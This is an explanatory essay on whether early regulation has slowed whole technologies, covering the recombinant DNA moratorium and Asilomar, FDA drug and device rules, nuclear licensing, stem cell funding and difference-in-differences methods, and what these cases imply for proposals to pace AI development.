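# How regulation has set the pace of whole technologies, and what would carry over to AI

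## What it means for a rule to set a technology's pace

Regulation of a new technology usually aims at safety, but it can also change how fast the technology develops. One historical claim is that rules imposed early in a technology's life can slow the whole field for decades. Four cases, all centred on the United States, can help test this claim.

- In 1974 a group of prominent molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they knew more about the danger.
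- Since 1962 US law has required a drug maker to show that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets it go on sale.
- US regulators license every nuclear power reactor, and in the 1970s they kept changing what a reactor needed in order to qualify, even while builders were at work on it.
- The FDA halted a number of trials of gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, after a volunteer died in one trial in 1999 and children in another developed leukaemia.

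People on opposing sides of the argument about AI cite this history. Those who want AI to develop more slowly cite it as evidence that this can be done. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answers people who assume that slowing a technology would be unheard of by listing valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics held back, including nuclear energy, recombinant DNA and vaccine trials that the FDA blocked. Others take the history as a warning. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that the outgoing adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, though by October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, was describing the government's practice as de facto licensing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats drug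 regulation as both a model and a warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He named cars, aircraft and drugs as the best analogies for regulating AI, but worried that drug regulators, whose process typically takes seven to eight years, would hold up the medicines that AI helps to invent.

The dispute has become more practical since Grace wrote. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

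### Pace and the stages of a technology

Pace is how fast a field moves by a stated measure, such as new drugs a year, reactors finished or trials begun. The measure has to be stated because two reasonable ones can give different answers. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that US regulators licensed fourteen reactors for construction during the "nuclear renaissance" that began in the 2000s, and that companies built two. The period looks much more like a revival when measured by licences than by reactors built.

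Rules also differ in which stage of a technology they affect. Researchers discover something, developers test it, companies sell it, and then its use spreads. A halt to laboratory experiments affects discovery. The gene therapy orders affected testing. The 1962 drug law governs sale, but it also affects testing because the proof it requires has to come from trials. A reactor licence permits someone to build an existing design, so its direct effect is on spread.

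A slowdown at one stage of a technology can slow another, most obviously because sales pay for research. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that nuclear power rules that applied only in the United States seem to have affected nuclear research globally, and that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. The age of the designs is some evidence for this, but engineers also stick with old designs when few customers are ordering new plants, whatever the reason.

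Proposals for AI also differ in the stage they would regulate. Amodei's June essay proposed letting the government block the release of a model that failed its tests, which is a rule about sale. Such a rule would not by itself prevent a company from training the next model, or from using an unreleased one for its own research. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed regulating discovery, through "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

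### The instruments

Lawyers and regulators have several ways to restrain a technology, and they differ mainly in what happens while nobody has decided anything.

- A moratorium is an agreed or ordered halt to a class of work, usually until a stated question is settled. Everyone stops, including people whose own project is harmless.
- Prior approval forbids an activity until an authority has judged evidence and said yes. The answer is no until then, so every month the authority spends reading is a month the developer waits.
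- A licence gives a particular holder permission to do something over a period, on conditions. Getting one normally takes prior approval, but the authority keeps its hold afterwards and may add conditions or withdraw the licence.
- A stop order works the other way round from approval: work continues unless the authority intervenes. The FDA's version is the clinical hold, which stops a human trial from starting or continuing.
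- Liability after harm involves no permission at all. A developer goes ahead and pays compensation if somebody is hurt and wins in court. A 1 per cent chance of a $500 million judgment adds $5 million to the expected cost of a project, which may or may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

An understaffed agency therefore slows the whole field when developers need its approval, but lets more work through when it can only issue stop orders.

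### Delay, deterrence and diversion

A rule can make the same work happen later (delay), prevent work from ever beginning (deterrence), or send people and money into different work (diversion).

Grace gives the example of strep A vaccines, whose human trials the FDA banned from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban seems to have delayed testing by some thirty years. Grace notes that strep A causes 500,000 deaths worldwide each year. How many of those deaths the ban caused depends on whether any of the blocked vaccines would have worked, which the trials would have tested. The ban may also have discouraged companies from designing vaccines they could not test.

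People can be deterred from pursuing a technology by a ban that does not exist. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

Karpf describes diversion when writing that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Diversion can also happen without regulation. Maas suggests that early money and attention for symbolic AI, which used hand-written rules and logic, may have held back neural networks by decades. Diversion differs from displacement, in which the restricted work itself moves to another country, sponsor or method.

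A rule can delay projects, prevent them or redirect them, and these effects add up differently over time. Suppose a field completes 100 projects a year. A rule that only adds two years to every project leaves the field 200 projects short of where it would have been, and the shortfall stays at 200 however long the rule lasts. If the rule instead prevents 30 projects a year, the shortfall is 300 after ten years and 900 after thirty. If those 30 teams switch to other projects in the field, the total is still 100 a year, and the change shows up only in a count by type of project.

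Grace defines slowing down AI to include a general loss of speed, a shift of effort towards less dangerous projects, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. This broad definition suits a survey of what one might do about AI, but it suits the study of history less well because these effects leave different kinds of evidence. Historians can find delays in dated paperwork, but they have no files on projects that nobody proposed.

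### A late start and a slower climb

Many measures of technical progress grow by doubling, and a pause affects these differently from a lasting drag. If a measure doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). If a moratorium stops the field for D of those years and growth then resumes at its old rate, the measure will have grown by only 2^((t−D)/T). The ratio of the first figure to the second is 2^(D/T), which doesn't depend on t, so the field stays behind by the same factor permanently.

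With a doubling time of two years, a three-year halt puts a field behind by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. Ten or fifty years later, the field is still 2.8 times behind and three years late.

Suppose instead that a rule halts nothing but makes each step more laborious, so the doubling time goes from two years to three. After t years, the gap is 2^(t/2) / 2^(t/3) = 2^(t/6), which doubles every six years without limit. The table compares the two rules, with the measure starting at 1.

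| Years since the rule began | No rule | Three-year halt | Doubling time of three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 22.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 64 | 22.6 | 16 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 11,585 | 1,024 |

The halt looks like the more damaging rule for the first nine years, so someone who compared the two rules after five years would wrongly conclude that the halt is the one that holds a field back for decades.

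The factor also depends on how fast the field was already moving. A one-year halt leaves the measure at a quarter of what it would have been if it doubles every six months, and about 7 per cent lower if it doubles every ten years. For people who want time to prepare, though, the lag in years may matter more than the factor. Amodei argues in the September essay that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety. Either kind of rule can provide that time. In the example above, a level that the unrestricted field reaches in six years takes nine under both rules.

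All this assumes that a halted field resumes at its old speed, but it may resume faster. If the inputs to a technology keep improving during a pause, creating what AI researchers call an overhang, the field can catch up quickly afterwards and shrink the gap. Not every measure doubles, either. Approved drugs and finished reactors come in modest numbers each year, so the arithmetic of the 100 projects is the better guide for them.

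### Collingridge's dilemma

Whether to write rules early is an old problem, and its best-known statement comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time people could see the pollution, millions of drivers and a large industry depended on the car as it was.

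If Collingridge was right, an early rule can do a lot to shape a technology, but the people writing it are partly guessing. The rule may then become harder to change, as the technology does. An agency builds its procedures around the rule, and companies that have paid to comply may not want newcomers to avoid the expense, so an early mistake could last.

Amodei's account of Anthropic's policy follows the dilemma closely. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the form AI's risks would take was too unclear for binding law, so the company came to favour rules requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, but that by 2026 the risks were clear enough to justify going further. The September essay compares slowing AI in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karpf objects to Amodei making this judgment, because Karpf thinks Amodei's company is winning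 the race that Amodei proposes to slow.

Collingridge thought control was possible. Genus and Stirling list remedies from his book, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations, and complain that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of the book. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, because knowledge and control vary from case to case. Knowledge of rare reactor accidents was poor, but control was strong because competent organisations ran the small number of facilities involved. With recombinant DNA, knowledge was poorer still, but control was stronger because the research depended largely on public money and the scientists knew one another. The article counts both as successes of risk management, though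 it notes that the recombinant DNA scientists may simply have been lucky. These are successes in safety, and the article allows that nuclear power may carry more precaution than perfect knowledge would justify, so a rule can succeed on safety and still delay a field by years.

### The argument, premise by premise

A single well-documented case would show that early rules *can* slow a field for decades. Predicting that they would slow AI requires more support, partly because people choose these examples for their slow progress. The United States has required aircraft to be certified since the 1920s, and aviation still grew enormously. The argument from history to AI has four premises.

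1. Early rules slowed these fields. On a stated measure, at a stated stage, each field moved more slowly than before or than people had good reason to expect.

2. The rules, and not other causes, did it. This requires a view of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule, which researchers usually build by comparing the restricted field with a similar unrestricted one. Fields can dawdle unaided: Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 what mould does to bacteria, and by Grace's account nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. For nuclear power, transhumanist_atom_understander names cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity as rival causes, and notes that French reactors ran at only 61 per cent of capacity in 1988, which would explain why France stopped building them. The same post concludes that the causes are easy to list and hard to rank.

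3. The effect lasted. The field did not catch up once the rule had been in place for a while, or once the authorities had relaxed it. A delay that stays at three years satisfies this premise only weakly, whereas a longer doubling time or continuing deterrence satisfies it in full.

4. The features responsible exist in AI. Maas doubts this for voluntary restraint. Past projects that governments or companies gave up tended to have a long road to an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, or a public that disliked them, and Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places AI among technologies so loosely defined that a rule may cover the wrong things or be easy to sidestep. Neither point settles the matter for compulsory rules, which can work on a company that would rather not stop.

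## How to tell whether a rule caused a slowdown

Suppose a government imposes a rule on a field, and the field's output falls by a third over the next five years. The rule may have caused the decline, but other causes could have produced the same result.

The decline may have begun before the rule, or with the accident that prompted it. A death in a clinical trial can frighten volunteers, investors and universities whether or not the regulator responds. If the regulator does respond within months, annual figures can't show how much of the decline each caused. Demand may also have dropped. Ji and Rogers (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts*, studied medical devices after Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, cut what it paid for them. Rogers estimates in *Research Statement* that these cuts, which concerned payment rather than approval, reduced new models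 by 29 per cent and patents by roughly 80 per cent. Or the field may have run out of easy discoveries. Once doctors have several good drugs for a disease, the next one has to be better, and finding it may take longer under any rules.

Growth proves as little as decline. If a field's tools are improving quickly, it can keep expanding under a rule that halves its growth.

### Three comparisons

The simplest method is to extend the old trend past the date of the rule and measure how far the field falls below it. Sam Peltzman's 1973 estimate of how many new drugs the 1962 drug law prevented relies on a projection of this kind. The method works only if nothing else changed at about the same time and the earlier years were typical. That is a lot to assume about a young field, where early successes may have been unusually frequent.

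Another method is to compare countries with different rules, as some studies of nuclear construction costs do. This accounts for anything that affected both countries, such as a worldwide fall in demand. But it works only if the countries would have followed similar trends without the rule, and if the rule's effects stop at the border. If restricted work moves abroad, the comparison exaggerates the loss, because the other country gains what the first one gives up. If companies everywhere design their products for the strict country's market, the comparison understates the loss. Strict rules can also help sales. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical device regulation in Europe and the United States and found signs that the stricter American testing gave buyers valuable information about the products, even though testing makes market entry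 slower and more expensive.

The third method, difference in differences, compares the parts of a field that a rule affects with the parts it doesn't. For example, a new rule might require prior approval for trials of implants but not of external devices.

| Trials begun per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants (affected) | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| External devices (unaffected) | 80 | 72 | −8 |
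| Difference between the changes | | | −22 |

A before-and-after comparison would blame the rule for 30 lost trials. But external devices lost 8 without any new rule, so if implants would have lost 8 as well, the rule accounts for 22. In symbols, with I for implants and E for external devices, the estimated effect is

(I after − I before) − (E after − E before) = −30 − (−8) = −22.

The estimated effect of the rule depends on whether we compare percentage changes or changes in the number of trials. Trials of external devices fell by 10 per cent. If implant trials had fallen by the same percentage, 90 would have remained, so by this measure the rule's effect was 20 trials.

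The crucial assumption is parallel trends, which *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines as both groups having the same expected change if neither had faced the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before the rule.

They also have to assume that nobody acted on the rule in advance. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the estimate is wrong by however much the decision to adopt a policy changed behaviour in the "before" period, when the policy had not yet taken effect. If companies hurried five implant trials to beat the deadline, the right starting figure is 95 and the effect is 17. Five of those 17 trials still took place, but earlier. Anticipation also complicates the check on earlier years. If two groups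 drift apart before a rule, they may have had different trends all along, or people may have been preparing for the rule, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out.

Finally, the rule must not affect the comparison group, even indirectly. If six of the 72 external trials came from teams that gave up on implants because of the rule, the number of external trials would have fallen to 66 without it, a loss of 14. The rule's estimated effect on implants then shrinks to 16.

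### Stem cells and federal money

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are cultures that keep renewing themselves. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded research.

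In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect by counting papers that cited 16 core articles on these cells, since anyone building on the early discoveries would almost certainly cite at least one of them. They used 51 core articles on RNA interference, a technique for switching genes off, as a comparison group. That field also took off in 1998 after an American breakthrough, and scientists told them that laboratories did not use both methods, so few people could switch between the two. Because the American share of science was shrinking anyway, they used data from 1996 to 2007 to measure how far American citations of the stem cell articles fell relative to foreign ones, beyond any similar change in RNA interference.

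| Year | US output as a percentage of the expected level |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 64 |
| 2000 | 89 |
| 2001 | 49 |
| 2002 | 42 |
| 2003 | 40 |
| 2004 | 67 |
| 2005 | 74 |
| 2006 | 66 |
| 2007 | 79 |

The shortfall averaged 41 per cent from 2002 to 2007 but was concentrated in the early years, and by 2007 it was small enough to be due to chance. Later work did not make up for the lost research. If expected output had been the same every year, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 would add up to about 2.8 years of research.

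Scientists recovered by finding other funding and partners. Those at the top 25 American universities had nearly caught up soon after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but did not keep falling.

Papers take six months to a year to appear, so a funding rule announced in August 2001 could hardly have halved that year's output. Furman and colleagues attribute the 2001 fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold, and they accept that uncertainty may explain some of the later decline too. Output was also low in 1999, before the policy existed. That may be noise from a tiny field, but it suggests reading single years cautiously.

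Bush's policy on embryonic stem cell research may not have been a restriction. The Clinton administration had invited grant applications but never awarded any grants, so Bush's policy released the first federal money for this research. It was stricter only than what scientists had expected from Clinton's guidelines.

The size of the estimated effect depends on the comparison group. The shortfall in 2002 and 2003 was 59 per cent when measured against RNA interference research and 36 per cent when measured against other stem cell research. The shortfall against other stem cell research had vanished by 2004 to 2007. Furman and colleagues distrust that comparison because scientists could easily move between the two kinds of stem cell work.

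The ratio of American to foreign papers also reflects America's position more than the pace of the field. If American and foreign laboratories each produce 50 papers a year and 10 of the American papers move abroad, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.67, although the world still gets 100 papers.

Other studies of the same policy reached a different conclusion. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 publications on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The American share was 34 per cent, the same as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem cell research. They concluded that after a brief lag the policy had no significant effect on the American total. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found that the American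 contribution was unchanged, and noted that people still disagreed about how to measure the policy's effects. These findings can be reconciled with an early slowdown, because a share taken over twelve years combines the slow early years, when the whole world published only 42 papers in five years, with the much larger output that followed.

The total also hides a loss in the work the policy targeted, the derivation of new cell lines, which Vakili and colleagues put at less than a tenth of publications. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the United States nearly lost its competence in derivation while doing well in the field overall.

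So the policy probably cut American follow-on research by between a third and three-fifths for two or three years. The effect then faded, although the policy stayed in force until 2009. Legal bans seem to have been harder to get around. Vakili and colleagues found that ten countries with tight restrictions, most of which made the research illegal, produced 11 per cent of publications on embryonic stem cells but 25 per cent of those on RNA interference.

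### Medical devices that moved to a lighter class

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device generally needs prior approval based on clinical evidence, which costs the company $75 million on average. A Class II device usually only needs to be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at a cost of about $24 million. For most Class I devices, the company just registers its factory. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had some reason to overstate their costs.

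*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, draft of December 2025) looked at what happened when the FDA, on its own initiative, moved twelve types of device from Class III down to Class II. Rogers left out moves that companies had petitioned for, and the data support that choice. After petitioned moves, patenting jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large as after the moves the FDA initiated. A company may well petition when it has a product nearly ready, in which case the invention is partly causing the rule change.

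Rogers compared the twelve with three control groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved to a lighter class only later. In 1994, for example, the FDA announced a lighter class for soft contact lenses that people take out each night but kept the strict class for lenses they sleep in, so the lenses for sleeping in were a natural comparison. In the decade before the changes, the affected devices and their matched controls showed no sign of diverging.

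After a move from Class III to Class II, annual patents per device type rose by 12 to 25, from an average of about 8. Submissions to the FDA rose from about one a year to four. A typical device type went from attracting a company new to the industry about once every fourteen years to attracting one every two years. Companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, against 50 per cent for the most experienced, as one would expect if the approval process itself had been the obstacle. Some of the early jump in submissions came from products that companies already sold in Europe rather than from new inventions, and patents climbed more slowly.

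Moves from Class II to Class I had weaker effects. Patenting rose by about 62 per cent, but this could have been chance in the comparison Rogers prefers. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72 per cent, a more reliable result.

The safety results are less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which reports no increase in severe adverse events. In Rogers's preferred comparison, moving from Class III to Class II added about three reported hospitalisations a year per device type, from a starting average of 0.25. The other two comparisons show increases of similar size, but they are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The increase may reflect more people using the devices, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve types to data on use. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent. Rogers attributes this fall mainly to lawsuits, because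 companies that no longer needed FDA clearance could no longer cite it as a defence in court.

If patenting would have been 20 a year without the approval requirement (the lower end of Rogers's range), the actual rate of 8 means the requirement suppressed about 60 per cent of it. That is close to the effect of the stem cell policy in its worst years, but the approval requirement was still holding back patenting on devices that had been around for many years. The FDA took about ten years to reach its announcement on contact lenses. The gains after reclassification also lasted. One likely reason the effects lasted longer for devices is that scientists could replace federal money with a donor's, whereas device companies could get permission to sell in the United States only from the FDA.

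These figures don't apply directly to a rule imposed early in a technology's life. Rogers studied improvements to established products, and the FDA chose relatively safe ones to move. Removing a rule from a mature device may also have a different effect from imposing it on a new device, when nobody yet knows how the device fails and test evidence is more valuable.

### Tests for the four cases

None of the four main cases offers a comparison this clean, so the evidence has to come from several weaker checks. The 1962 drug law applied to every new drug on the American market, so there are no unaffected new American drugs to compare. Reactor requirements changed so often that there is no single "before" period. The gene therapy orders closely followed the injuries that prompted them, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The recombinant DNA pause was short and affected a field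 that had barely begun.

- Did the field slow down after the rule, or at least after people could see it coming? An earlier decline needs another explanation.
- Did similar work outside the rule do better on the same measure? The answer counts for less if people could move between the two.
- Is there direct evidence of the rule at work, such as longer waits, higher costs or abandoned applications? The effect should be largest where the rule was strictest or where developers were least able to cope with it.
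- How much of the fall was displacement? A national loss can leave the pace of the whole field unchanged.
- What happened when the authorities loosened the rule? A quick recovery points to the rule as the cause, but a slow one could mean either that something else was to blame or that skilled people and suppliers had left.
- How many years did the shortfall last, and did it shrink while the rule stayed in force?

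## The recombinant DNA moratorium as a voluntary pause

Scientists often make recombinant DNA by splicing a gene from another organism into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Bacteria that take up the combined molecule copy the foreign gene along with their own, and may make the protein it codes for, such as human insulin.

This is the only one of the four cases in which the people doing the restricted work asked for the restriction. The pause also came earliest in its technology's development, when an easy way of making recombinant DNA was little more than a year old.

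### From one experiment to a general pause

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is used in most biology laboratories. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to the podcast Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg first told Pollack to get lost, then consulted friends and colleagues, and halted the experiment that December because he couldn't convince himself it was free of risk. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) reports that Pollack also drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

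Some evidence was reassuring even then. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the available data showed no change in their cancer rates.

Berg's pause applied to only one laboratory, and the work soon became much easier. Mertz discovered that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to one another, which reduced the number of enzymes needed from six to two. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described what the enzyme could do at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private meeting of specialists. On the last morning, after about half an hour's discussion, those still present voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant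 DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that only a slim majority wanted to publish the letter.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee. In July 1974 it published what became known as the Berg letter, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, that their strain did not already have;
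- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The letter asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" a third, much broader type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting in early 1975. The moratorium was therefore narrow, and it came with a date for scientists to reconsider it.

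### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the detailed restrictions being proposed, while others thought those restrictions too weak. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions to match, so that nobody had to choose between a ban and no rules. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, also promoted using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five opposed the organisers' full statement, including Watson and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen. The new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim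 rules the next day.

Detailed guidelines took another sixteen months. A draft in mid-1975 was looser than the Asilomar statement, and Berg and many other scientists protested until the committee tightened it. The NIH released the final version on 23 June 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two kinds of containment the guidelines required. Physical containment kept organisms inside the room. It ranged from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment was meant to ensure that any organism that escaped would die. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely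 to settle in the human bowel. EK2 meant a weakened strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. EK3 meant an EK2 strain that scientists had also tested for safety by feeding it to animals. Every permitted experiment received a grade on both scales.

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts held a heated, televised meeting on whether to ban all recombinant DNA research, including at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The city imposed its own halt and appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists. After public hearings, it passed an ordinance in 1977 that allowed the research but added requirements for containment and health monitoring.

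By then the evidence suggested that the research was safe. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* might become a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH first substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, effective January 1979, and then revised them roughly every three months for the next few years. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research.

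### Why scientists complied

By all accounts, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. But nobody policed it, and much of the testimony comes from its organisers, so a quiet breach might have gone unrecorded.

The most detailed study of their motives is *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), an earlier work by Katja Grace, whose list of slowed technologies opened this history. She interviewed Berg and David Baltimore, another of the conference's organisers, and the geneticist George Church, who entered the field at about that time but was not at Asilomar. The field was small, and the people asking for restraint were its leaders, three of whom later won Nobel Prizes. The committee had also kept its list of experiments short, partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. Boyer and Cohen, who were ahead in the new technique, signed as well, so a scientist who held back was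 not simply leaving the field to them. A company that supplied enzymes to Maxine Singer, an organiser of both the Gordon Conference and Asilomar, also enclosed a notice that buyers were not to use them for the deferred experiments.

Public money mattered more for the guidelines than for the moratorium. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw support from anyone who ignored the guidelines, but in 1974 it had not made funding conditional on observing the moratorium. Britain relied less on persuasion. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. After the Berg letter, the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's work, in effect banned the experiments that the letter named.

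The threat of outside control grew as the pause went on. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin told the scientists how courts might hold them liable for injuries, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH a few months later, thought the lawyers' session made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. That threat helps explain why they accepted rules in 1975, but not why they had stopped work the summer before. Members of Congress later introduced several bills, none of which passed.

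The guidelines did not bind private companies, yet Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry followed them. Companies had good reason to, because Joseph Califano, the health secretary under President Carter, instructed the FDA to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. For anyone who hoped to sell a drug made this way, following the voluntary guidelines was in effect a condition of approval.

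### How much time the field lost

The length of the pause depends on what one counts as its end.

| Possible end of the pause | Date | Time since the Berg letter |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at Asilomar to resume work | February 1975 | 7 months |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | 23 months |
| First substantial relaxation | January 1979 | 53 months |

Fredrickson treats the vote at Asilomar as the end of the halt, whereas Peterson writes that experiments resumed after the guidelines came out in 1976. Both may be right about different experiments. After Asilomar, a laboratory with ordinary equipment could do work that the interim rules graded low-risk. But higher-risk experiments needed weakened bacteria that scientists were still developing, or rooms that few universities had. Changes to Berg's laboratory had already cost tens of thousands of dollars, and some of the experiments he wanted to do would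 have required more. In the months before the guidelines appeared, a colleague warned Fredrickson that scientists were "close to mutiny" over the wait, which suggests that a good deal of work was still held up.

Counting papers or projects would not show how much research the field lost, because the easy method was so new in 1974 that there is no earlier trend to extend. Berg told Grace that scientists made a huge number of recombinants under the guidelines, but a field starting from almost nothing will grow quickly under most rules. There is no good foreign comparison either, since Britain also paused, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. These shared restrictions must also have limited how much research moved abroad, because a scientist could not escape them just by going to another leading country.

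The moratorium does not seem to have deterred investors. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared.

In Cambridge, strict local rules may even have helped the biotechnology industry. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that regulation enabled the commercial industry in the Boston area. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, an account of this research, explains that lenders and property developers wanted to know that a laboratory would remain legal before they paid for one. The explanation is plausible, but Boston also had Harvard, MIT and large teaching hospitals, so the industry might have gathered there under looser rules too. Either way, Cambridge's strict ordinance did not keep companies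 away.

Based on these dates, the moratorium and the wait for guidelines probably delayed the restricted experiments by seven months to two years, and the most strictly graded work by up to four and a half years. The field as a whole must have been delayed less, since much of its work was never under the moratorium and scientists could often choose a different experiment.

### The race to make insulin

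The best-documented example of such a change of plan is the race to make human insulin, which Yi (2025) reconstructs in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. People with diabetes were an obvious market for insulin made in bacteria. After Asilomar, the leading competitors were Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard, Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, and Boyer's Genentech.

The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene, out of concern that DNA taken from human or animal cells might carry unknown fragments, including genes of hidden viruses. They did not cover genes that chemists assembled from scratch, which contained nothing unknown. Boyer had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two chemists at the City of Hope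 hospital near Los Angeles, to build an artificial insulin gene.

Genentech and the City of Hope team first tested the approach on somatostatin, a human hormone smaller than insulin, and announced success in December 1977. In September 1978 they produced human insulin in bacteria, a few months before the NIH relaxed its rules. The drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982.

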